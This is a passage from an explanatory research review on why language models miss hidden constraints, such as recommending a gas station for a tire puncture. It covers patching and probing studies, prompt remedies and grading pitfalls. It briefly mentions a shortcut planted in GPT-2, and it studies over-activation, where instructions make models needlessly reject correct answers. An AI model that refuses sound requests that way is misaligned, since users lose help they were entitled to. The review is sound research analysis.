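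In 2025, Sun and colleagues applied the idea of competition to hallucination. They propose that a model produces a false statement when associations between fragments of the prompt and the false answer outweigh those that support the true one. To find the responsible fragment, they randomize the rest of the prompt and check whether the error persists. Hu and colleagues explain the scientist questions similarly, with a learned path to the wrong answer that can outweigh the correct one.

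These findings make it plausible that topic and service compete in the tire question. But none of the studies tested recommendations, so they can't show which of the two a recommendation depends on.

### Similar states, different predictions

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, give a reason to expect misleading results if researchers skip the interventions and only measure how close "gas station" is to "tire repair" at each layer. They placed the same word in two contexts, such as "dark cloud" and "data cloud", and compared its hidden states across the layers of GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. For each model, they used up to 167 pairs of unrelated meanings and up to 94 pairs in which one meaning had developed from the other.

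The table shows the typical cosine distance between the two hidden states for unrelated meanings, where 0 means that the vectors point the same way:

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In all three models, the states moved apart and then partly back together, but the predictions for the next word kept moving apart and differed most in the late layers, where the states had become more alike. Two businesses could likewise have high similarity scores in the late layers even though the model responds to them very differently.

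Scott and colleagues then swapped the hidden states between the two contexts and measured how many of the ten most likely next words matched those of the context that supplied the states. In Qwen2.5-32B, about 24% matched after a swap in the early layers, 66% to 69% in the middle layers and 95% in the late layers. The researchers take this as causal evidence that the late states determine the output.

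The late result is not very surprising, because a swap close to the output replaces nearly everything that the prediction at that position depends on, so most of the donor's prediction has to come with it. Swaps in the middle layers are more informative, because much of the network still has to process the swapped state.

One of their printed examples also shows how easily a patching test can go wrong. It compares "I went to the bank for money" with "I went to the bank for fishing". A left-to-right model has the same hidden state at "bank" in both sentences, because the word that shows which meaning is intended comes later, so swapping the two states would have no effect.

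### Patching a hidden constraint

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) applied these methods to hidden constraints, including the kind in the car wash question. They studied the hidden states of two open-weight models on 100 scenarios. Each scenario had a version in which the constraint applied (Active), one in which it didn't (Removed) and one that stated it outright (Explicit).

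They first trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that receives a hidden state and predicts something about the prompt. Here it had to tell Active prompts from Removed ones using the hidden state at the last token. Then they patched. They copied that state from the Explicit version into the other two versions, at the layer where the probe worked best, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one:

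| | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for the probe | 27 | 20 |
| Probe accuracy | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Active, before and after patching | +1.40 → +7.78 | +0.49 → +0.42 |
| Removed, before and after patching | +1.66 → +0.82 | +0.05 → +0.07 |

The patch pushed Qwen3-14B strongly toward the right answer on Active prompts and had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that both models encode whether the constraint applies and that the failure is in *routing* this information into the decision.

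The probe results don't establish that much, because the probe only had to distinguish between two versions of a prompt, and differences in wording may have been enough. The scenarios come from HOB, and when Li and colleagues audited 100 of HOB's pairs, only 4 met their standard for a minimal edit. The two versions differed in length by an average of 10.2 words. The probe for GPT-OSS-20B was already 82% accurate at layer 2. That is early for the model to have inferred an unstated requirement, but a difference in wording could already be detectable there.

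Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *COMPASS* (2026), which presents a method for locating the attention heads behind correct reasoning, reports that many heads contain decodable information about whether an answer is correct, but very few affect the output through that information.

To measure routing directly, the study correlated the probe's output with the model's preference for the correct answer. The correlations at the best layers were weak (0.13 and 0.22). But a model that used the constraint perfectly could also produce a weak correlation, because it would favor the correct answer in both versions, while the probe's output would be high for one and low for the other.

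The patching result for Qwen3-14B has at least two explanations. The patch may have copied the information that the constraint applies, or it may have copied the Explicit prompt's answer, with or without that information. The second is possible because the hidden state at the last token may already lean toward an answer by layer 27 of about 40.

A single hidden state can sometimes carry enough information to produce a correct answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied late-layer states from a model's step-by-step solution into a run that had to answer immediately. In Llama 3.1 8B, 17% of these states on average were enough to produce the correct answer. Turning the last hidden state toward a direction built from the successful states for the same question raised average accuracy from 46% to 85%, while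 a direction averaged over all the questions in a task left it at 46%. The useful content was therefore specific to each question, and some of it may have been the answer itself.

Neither explanation accounts easily for the Removed prompts. Whether the patched state represented "the constraint applies" or contained the Explicit prompt's answer, it should have moved those prompts well toward the constraint-respecting answer, which is wrong for them. The shift was in that direction but was only 0.84, compared with 6.38 on the Active prompts. Li, Krishnan and Padman count the small shift as a good sign, because a remedy shouldn't worsen answers to questions without a constraint. Copying donor states from unrelated scenarios would help explain why the shift was so small. The paper mentions such a control but reports no results from it.

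The averages also include scenarios that the model already got right. Qwen3-14B favored the correct answer by 1.40 before any patching, so a larger average doesn't show how many wrong recommendations the patch corrected.

The null result for GPT-OSS-20B is also hard to interpret. In ordinary use, stating the constraint raised this model's accuracy from 76.5% to 94.1%, so the information reaches the answer by some route. That route may run through other layers or earlier tokens, and the authors acknowledge that patching a single layer could miss it. The model's scores before patching were also close to zero, so the researchers may have measured it before its answer had begun to form.

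The study doesn't break down its patching results by type of constraint, so the results don't show whether the model processes a business that lacks a service the same way as a car wash that needs a car. Li and colleagues limit their claims about HOB and CORE-100 to behavior, and call probing and patching on minimal pairs "a natural next step".

### Themes that favor walking or driving

A smaller investigation is closer to the case of a broad topic influencing a practical choice. *Playing around with circuit tracing*, a personal project page, examines how Qwen3-14B chooses between walking and driving to an unnamed destination. The model's answer switched from walking to driving at around 6 kilometers. The project compared the model's features at 3, 6 and 9 kilometers and found 562 that appeared at all three distances.

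Few of the features seemed to represent whether a distance was walkable. Many more concerned transport in general, such as public transit or places where people depend on cars. Strengthening the public transit features moved the model toward walking, and strengthening the car dependence features moved it toward driving, although the prompt mentioned neither. When the choice was between walking and cycling, the same changes had small and inconsistent effects. The features apparently shift the model toward or away from driving in general.

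A category-level association might look like this inside the network. But the project kept only features present at all three distances, which favors general themes over features specific to particular distances. It also covers only one model and reports the effects only as charts. The question also has no hidden constraint, so following a general theme isn't necessarily a mistake here.

### A test for the gas station

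A test of the tire question has to separate a business's connection with cars from its ability to repair them, which usually go together. A parking garage is a better test case than a gas station because it is closely connected with cars but almost never repairs them, while some gas stations patch tires.

Suppose a driver has a puncture and can go to a florist nearby or a mechanic across town. Researchers run this prompt and replace the hidden state at "florist" with the state at the same position in a prompt that names another business. A positive decision score here means that the model favors the nearby business. An *association pathway* would raise this score for any business connected with cars. A pathway that depends on the service would raise it only for a business that does the repair:

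| Business in the donor prompt | Connected with cars | Repairs tires | Expected if association decides | Expected if service decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | No | No | Little change | Little change |
| Parking garage | Yes | No | Score rises | Little change |
| Tire shop | Yes | Yes | Score rises | Score rises |

A real model may well do some of both. If the bakery raised the score by 0.2, the parking garage by 3.0 and the tire shop by 4.0, the share due to the connection with cars would be roughly

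$$\frac{3.0 - 0.2}{4.0 - 0.2} \approx 0.74$$

The gas station can then serve as a fourth donor, and its position between the garage and the tire shop would be informative. The comparison would also need many other sets of businesses, such as a medical supply store, a clinic and a bookshop for someone who needs stitches, because the result for one set could depend on its particular wording.

The prompts need the same checks as the pairs in CORE-100. Only the business should change, its name should have the same number of tokens in every version, and people should agree on the right choice. The model should answer with a letter, and each letter should stand for the nearby business half the time. Otherwise a patch that changes the business's name could alter the answer just by making a different word likely. Some prompts should also describe the puncture without the word "tire", for example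 as a nail and a slow leak, because otherwise the model could favor "tire shop" through a word-level association.

The order of the sentences matters because, as in the "bank" example, a hidden state can reflect only the text up to that point. If the prompt names the business before the puncture, the hidden state at the business can't reflect the driver's need, and any effect of the need has to arise later. If the puncture comes first, the hidden state at the business may already reflect a comparison of the two. Researchers should test both orders.

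They should also patch every layer at several positions, including the business, the description of the puncture and the end of the prompt. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) shows that position can matter a lot. When researchers gave models a line of verse ending in "grief" and patched in the state from a version ending in "pain", one model finished the couplet with "rain". In the larger Qwen3 models, patching the last word of the first line clearly affected the rhyme, but patching the line break right after it had no effect distinguishable from noise. For the tire question, an effect confined to the last position in the late layers would be weak evidence, because the patch might just carry over the donor's answer.

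After finding the positions, researchers can use path patching to look for the heads that carry the effect, choosing them on half of the scenarios and testing them on the rest. They can compare the chosen heads with the controls used in *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of deceptive answers: random heads, random heads from the same layers, and donor values from unrelated runs. If any of these controls worked as well, the effect wouldn't be specific to the chosen heads.

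Switching the heads off would then show whether the wrong recommendations depend on them. With the heads still off, researchers should also ask the model directly whether parking garages repair tires. If that answer changes along with the recommendation, the heads carry information about what services garages offer, and the apparent shortcut may be a factual error.

The results would support an association pathway if the parking garage moved the score much more than the bakery did, and by a similar amount whether the driver needed a tire patched or a gearbox replaced. Switching off the responsible attention heads should also reduce the wrong recommendations without changing the model's answers about the garage's services.

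The results would count against the hypothesis if the parking garage had no more effect than the bakery while the tire shop had a large one, or if the garage's effect disappeared once the prompts matched in wording and length. If even the tire shop did not change the score at any layer or position, the test would be uninformative, because the patches would have missed the places where the model uses information about the business.

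## What makes a model less prone to the shortcut?

Switching off a few attention heads weakened the shortcut planted in GPT-2, but nobody has identified such heads for recommendations. Most people who build on a language model can't change its internals but can change the prompt, so most of the remedies researchers have tested are instructions to work out what a goal requires before answering.

### Writing down the task first

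Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question with six different system prompts (instructions a model receives before the user's question). Jo ran each prompt 20 times, with the car wash 100 meters away. One instruction, STAR, comes from job interview coaching and has the model write out the situation, task, action and result in that order. Another prompt supplied a profile of the user, Sarah, whose 2022 Honda Civic was parked in her driveway. After a wrong or unclear answer, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked.

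| System prompt | Recommended driving | Corrected after the follow-up | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 95% | 4.6 s |
| Expert role | 0 of 20 | 100% | 7.6 s |
| Role and profile | 6 of 20 | 100% | 8.8 s |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 | 67% | 7.9 s |
| Role, STAR and profile | 19 of 20 | 0% | 9.1 s |
| All of these and retrieved background | 20 of 20 | – | 8.3 s |

The first version of the paper by Li and colleagues summarizes this study as a rise from 30% to 85%. Those are the results of two alternative prompts, 30% with the profile and 85% with STAR, and both started from 0%.

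Claude was told in the profile prompt that the car was at home, but it still recommended driving in only 6 of 20 answers. So the wrong answers can't all come from assuming that the car is already at the car wash.

Longer answers alone don't explain STAR's effect, because with only the expert role, Claude took almost as long to respond but never recommended driving. Jo attributes the gain to the task line, which was mainly about the car in all 17 correct answers, as in "Get your car to the car wash", and about the person in the three wrong ones. Once the requirement is in the text, it can influence every later word. This explanation is plausible, but Jo didn't test it by swapping the task lines between answers.

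Some of the smaller findings rest on very few answers. Adding the profile to STAR produced two more correct answers, and adding the retrieved background produced one more. Jo also reports a "recovery paradox", in which STAR makes a wrong answer harder to correct, but the evidence is only four wrong answers: three with STAR alone, two of which Claude corrected, and one with STAR and the profile.

A larger gap is that Jo never asked about an errand where walking is the right choice, so the results can't show whether STAR helped Claude identify the constraint or just made it more likely to recommend driving.

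### The same instruction in a longer prompt

Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, added STAR to the system prompt of InterviewMate, an app that coaches people during job interviews. That prompt had grown to more than 60 lines. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the original ten-line STAR prompt led to the right answer in all 20 trials, and in another 100. Inside the long prompt, the same STAR instructions did so in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

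Jo argues that the long prompt made the model answer before it reasoned, because it contained instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which favor an early conclusion. In one manual trial, the response began with the wrong advice, "Short answer: Walk", then went through the STAR steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

The experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to 30–60 words, and Jo didn't test it with only the answer-first instructions removed. Jo also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so it is unclear how much of the 100% was due to STAR and how much to the newer model. Jo's temperature setting also switched off the model's extended thinking, which might have allowed it to reason before answering.

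A result from a short test prompt may not carry over to a product, so a company that adds such an instruction should test it inside the product's full prompt.

### Warning the model about a trap

Wu and colleagues tested three short instructions with two models on all of SaliTrap, their set of impossible requests. The first was to check that the task was feasible, the second was to give an explicit verdict on feasibility before anything else, and the third was a warning that the request might rest on an impossible premise. All three raised the share of traps the models avoided. The open-ended check helped most and the compulsory verdict least. Wu and colleagues suggest that the verdict sometimes became a formality that didn't affect the rest of the answer.

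They also show why a net gain can be misleading. If an instruction fixes a share *R* of the requests and breaks a share *Q* that the model previously handled correctly, the measured gain is

$$\text{gain} = R - Q$$

A gain of 20 points could mean that 20 answers were fixed and none broken, or that 35 were fixed and 15 broken. But in SaliTrap, *Q* counts only traps that the model stops avoiding. If an instruction also made the model reject sensible requests, those rejections would not affect *Q*.

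### Scoring a remedy on both versions

Li and colleagues tested a similar instruction on the 500 prompts of HOB. It told the model to list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering. The table gives strict accuracy (all ten answers correct):

| Model | All prompts | Constraint applies | Constraint removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% → 74.8% | 71.8% → 82.4% | 58.9% → 70.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.2% → 57.8% | 66.9% → 57.0% | 28.4% → 58.2% |
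| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% → 74.8% | 84.5% → 84.5% | 60.3% → 61.7% |

The instruction made Llama 4 Scout less inclined to act on a constraint, whether or not there was one. Llama got about 14 fewer prompts right out of the 142 with a constraint and about 42 more right out of the 141 without one. Its total score therefore rose, as GPT-5.4's did, even though it became worse at noticing hidden constraints.

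Less over-activation is still an improvement. Based on HOB's figures, the instruction looks worthwhile for GPT-5.4 even when the two kinds of prompt are considered separately, because the model improved on both.

That gain did not carry over to CORE-100, the set of closely matched pairs. Li and colleagues ran four instructions on both versions of its 100 scenarios, with seven answers to each prompt. They calculated the change in selectivity:

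$$\Delta S = \Delta p_A - \Delta p_R$$

| Model | Think step by step | List preconditions | Break down the goal | Imagine the place is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 | −0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 | +0.026 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 | −0.311 |

Instructing GPT-5.4 to list preconditions raised its $p_A$ by only 0.004 and its $p_R$ by 0.049. The instruction would have seemed harmless in a test that used only prompts with a constraint.

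The first three columns contain 12 comparisons that Li and colleagues had *preregistered*, or committed to in writing before collecting the data. With 12 comparisons, a few may look significant by chance. The Holm correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest *p*-value by 12, the next by 11, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer below 0.05. The smallest *p*-value was 0.0032, for telling DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal, and 12 × 0.0032 = 0.038. The next was 0.0102, and 11 × 0.0102 = 0.112, so only the first comparison remained significant. The instruction raised R1's selectivity by 0.041, but R1 was already among the most selective models. The same instruction lowered GPT-OSS-120B's selectivity by 0.056, although that loss was not significant after the correction.

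Li and colleagues say they can't attribute the disagreement between HOB and CORE-100 to a single factor. HOB's paired prompts differ in more than the constraint, and a language model graded the free-form answers. Two people who regraded a sample agreed with its grades on only 87% and 75% of the answers to prompts without a constraint. Llama 4 Scout, which had the most room to improve, wasn't among the four models in the CORE-100 test, so the instruction might still help weaker models.

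The first version of the paper proposed that listing conditions works because the model gives itself the hint it was missing. CORE-100 doesn't support this for GPT-5.4. Stating the prerequisite in the prompt raised the model's $p_A$ from 0.916 to 0.970, but asking the model to list the conditions itself raised it only to 0.920. Either the model's lists left out the condition that mattered, or they included it and the choice didn't change.

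The most damaging instruction, shown in the last column, told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, and to consider whether its answer would still achieve the goal. DeepSeek R1's $p_A$ hardly changed (−0.003), but its $p_R$ rose from 0.121 to about 0.43. The tire question suggests how this could happen. If a driver needs fuel and the model imagines that the gas station is unavailable, going there no longer achieves the goal, so the model rejects a good answer. Li and colleagues kept this instruction out of the main comparison because it hints at the contrast that the pairs measure.

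### When the judge knows the constraint

The grading method can also hide a good remedy or make a bad one look useful. Developers often have a language model grade answers and tell it what each question is meant to test. The risk with paired prompts is that developers will use the same notes for both versions.

Li and colleagues tested this on 480 CORE-100 answers whose choices a simple parsing program had already extracted. GPT-5.4 graded every answer twice, once with the scenario's notes, which included the constraint, and once with only the question, the correct answer and the response. Without the notes, it agreed with the parser on all 480 answers. With the notes, it agreed on only 25 of the 120 answers to prompts without the constraint, but still on all 360 answers to the other versions.

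Of those 120 answers, 96 were correct, but the judge marked 95 of those 96 wrong. A developer relying on the judge would have measured an over-activation rate of 99% when the true rate was 20%. An instruction that reduced over-activation would have seemed to have almost no benefit, because the judge would have rejected the improved answers too.

HOB's own judge used the same format, but its notes indicated when the constraint had been removed, so HOB's scores don't contain an error this large.

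### More reasoning, and separate questions

Asking a model to think step by step changed selectivity on CORE-100 by at most 0.013. Li and colleagues didn't test the effect of a larger thinking budget on the pairs. In TrapQA, more thinking sharply reduced errors for Claude and DeepSeek but not for GPT or Gemini, though those questions were about scientists and had no versions without the constraint. DeepSeek R1 always reasons before it answers, but its selectivity still collapsed under the counterfactual instruction, so reasoning didn't protect it from bad advice in the prompt.

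Hu and colleagues propose three remedies but leave them for future work. A model could identify the deciding condition before answering. A system could compare the answer with the model's replies to separate factual questions. If the two conflict, it could ask again or decline to answer.

The published results allow a rough estimate of how many errors the second remedy would catch. Under this remedy, a system could flag an answer whenever the replies to the two factual questions together point to the other scientist. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low thinking, this would catch 424 of the 699 errors, those in which both replies were right. It would miss the other 275, and it would wrongly flag a correct answer whenever both replies were wrong.

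Catching about 61% of the errors by asking two extra short questions would be useful if the system seldom flags correct answers. But Hu and colleagues knew which fact to ask about because they had built each question around it. For the tire question, a person or model would first have to identify whether gas stations repair tires as the fact to check, and a model taking the shortcut may fail to do this.

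### Training on contrasting pairs

Developers could also train a model on paired prompts with different right answers. Li and colleagues cite a precedent, a 2020 paper by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton on learning from "counterfactually-augmented data", but did not train a model this way themselves. Neither did Jo, Wu and colleagues or Hu and colleagues.

A small calculation shows why both halves of the pair matter. Suppose that the link between gas stations and cars adds *a* to the decision score in favor of the gas station, whatever the driver needs. The need subtracts *c* for a puncture and adds *c* for fuel. If the gas station and the mechanic are the only possible answers, the training loss (the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the right answers) is

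$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{a-c}\right) + \log\left(1 + e^{-a-c}\right)$$

With the made-up values of *a* = 2.0 and *c* = 0.8 from the first tire example, the scores are +1.2 for the puncture, which is wrong, and +2.8 for fuel, and the loss is 1.52. For any fixed *c*, the loss is lowest when *a* is 0. With *c* still at 0.8, the scores are then −0.8 and +0.8, both answers are right, and the loss is 0.74. Training on the pair therefore reduces the model's reliance on the topic.

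If the training set contains only puncture cases, the second term disappears and the loss keeps falling as *a* becomes more negative. The model then learns to avoid gas stations even for fuel, and one-sided tests fail to detect this over-activation.

Balanced pairs have a drawback too. Drivers need fuel far more often than they have punctures, so favoring the gas station is a useful default when a request is vague, and training on equal numbers of fuel and puncture requests could weaken that default. The pairs also have to be closely matched, or a model can learn to respond to incidental words such as "gift card".

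The closest training result comes from the experiment with invented cities, which taught models particular facts in a more usable form but didn't teach them to check what a business offers.

### Looking up what the business offers

A lookup can supply a fact the model lacks, but the model also has to use it. Supplying both scientists' profiles removed nearly all the errors in TrapQA, but telling Claude where Sarah's car was parked produced the right answer only 30% of the time. The profiles probably helped more because the scientist questions asked about the kind of fact they contained. The car wash question doesn't mention where the car is, so the model had to work out that the driveway mattered. A list of services should be closer to the scientist profiles, since a driver who asks about a tire repair has already named the service to look for.

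Unlike these profiles, real listings rarely state what a business doesn't do, so a missing entry for tire repair may only mean the listing is incomplete. A directory might also file the gas station under "automotive", which would strengthen the association that caused the problem. A sensible system would search for the specific service, treat an unlisted service as unknown, and suggest calling the business. Hu and colleagues turned off web search in all their tests, and the other prompting experiments supplied any extra facts in the prompt, so none of this work tested whether a model would look up a service before recommending a business.

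Of these remedies, only the prompting instructions were tested on service recommendations, as part of HOB and CORE-100. Li and colleagues report the combined effect across all constraint types, so the effect on service questions alone is unknown. On CORE-100, models already satisfied nearly all the scope constraints that applied, so the useful improvement would be to reduce over-activation, but the instructions were designed mainly to help models identify constraints.

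### What a practitioner can check

Someone who runs a recommendation assistant can test it with small changes to the same question. In this example, the driver can go to a nearby business or to a mechanic across town, and the prompt gives the nearby business's full list of services:

| What changes | Driver's need | Nearby business | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Puncture repair | "Gas station": fuel, air, snacks | Mechanic |
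| The name | Puncture repair | "Auto center": fuel, air, snacks | Mechanic |
| The need | Air for a soft tire | "Gas station": fuel, air, snacks | Nearby business |
| The constraint | Puncture repair | "Gas station": fuel, air, puncture repair | Nearby business |

If only the second answer is wrong, the name changed the recommendation. If the model sends the driver to the mechanic in either of the last two rows, that is over-activation. Listing the services gives the model the deciding fact, so the test also needs versions without the list, preferably with a business whose services nobody disputes, such as a parking garage.

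The test should use the assistant's full system prompt, vary the order of the options, and keep the constraint out of the grader's instructions. It also needs many scenarios, because asking one question 50 times mostly measures how the model handles that question. With 50 scenarios and an error rate of 20%, the 95% interval is roughly 9% to 31% if the model answers each scenario the same way every time. A test that small can't detect a change of four percentage points, about the size of the only gain on CORE-100 that remained significant after correction.

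How much each of the two error rates matters depends on how often each kind of request comes up. Suppose a hidden constraint rules out the tempting answer in 100 of every 1,000 requests, and DeepSeek R1's rates on CORE-100 apply. The model would miss about 4 of those 100 constraints with or without the counterfactual instruction. Among the other 900 requests, the instruction would raise the number of needlessly rejected answers from about 109 to 386.
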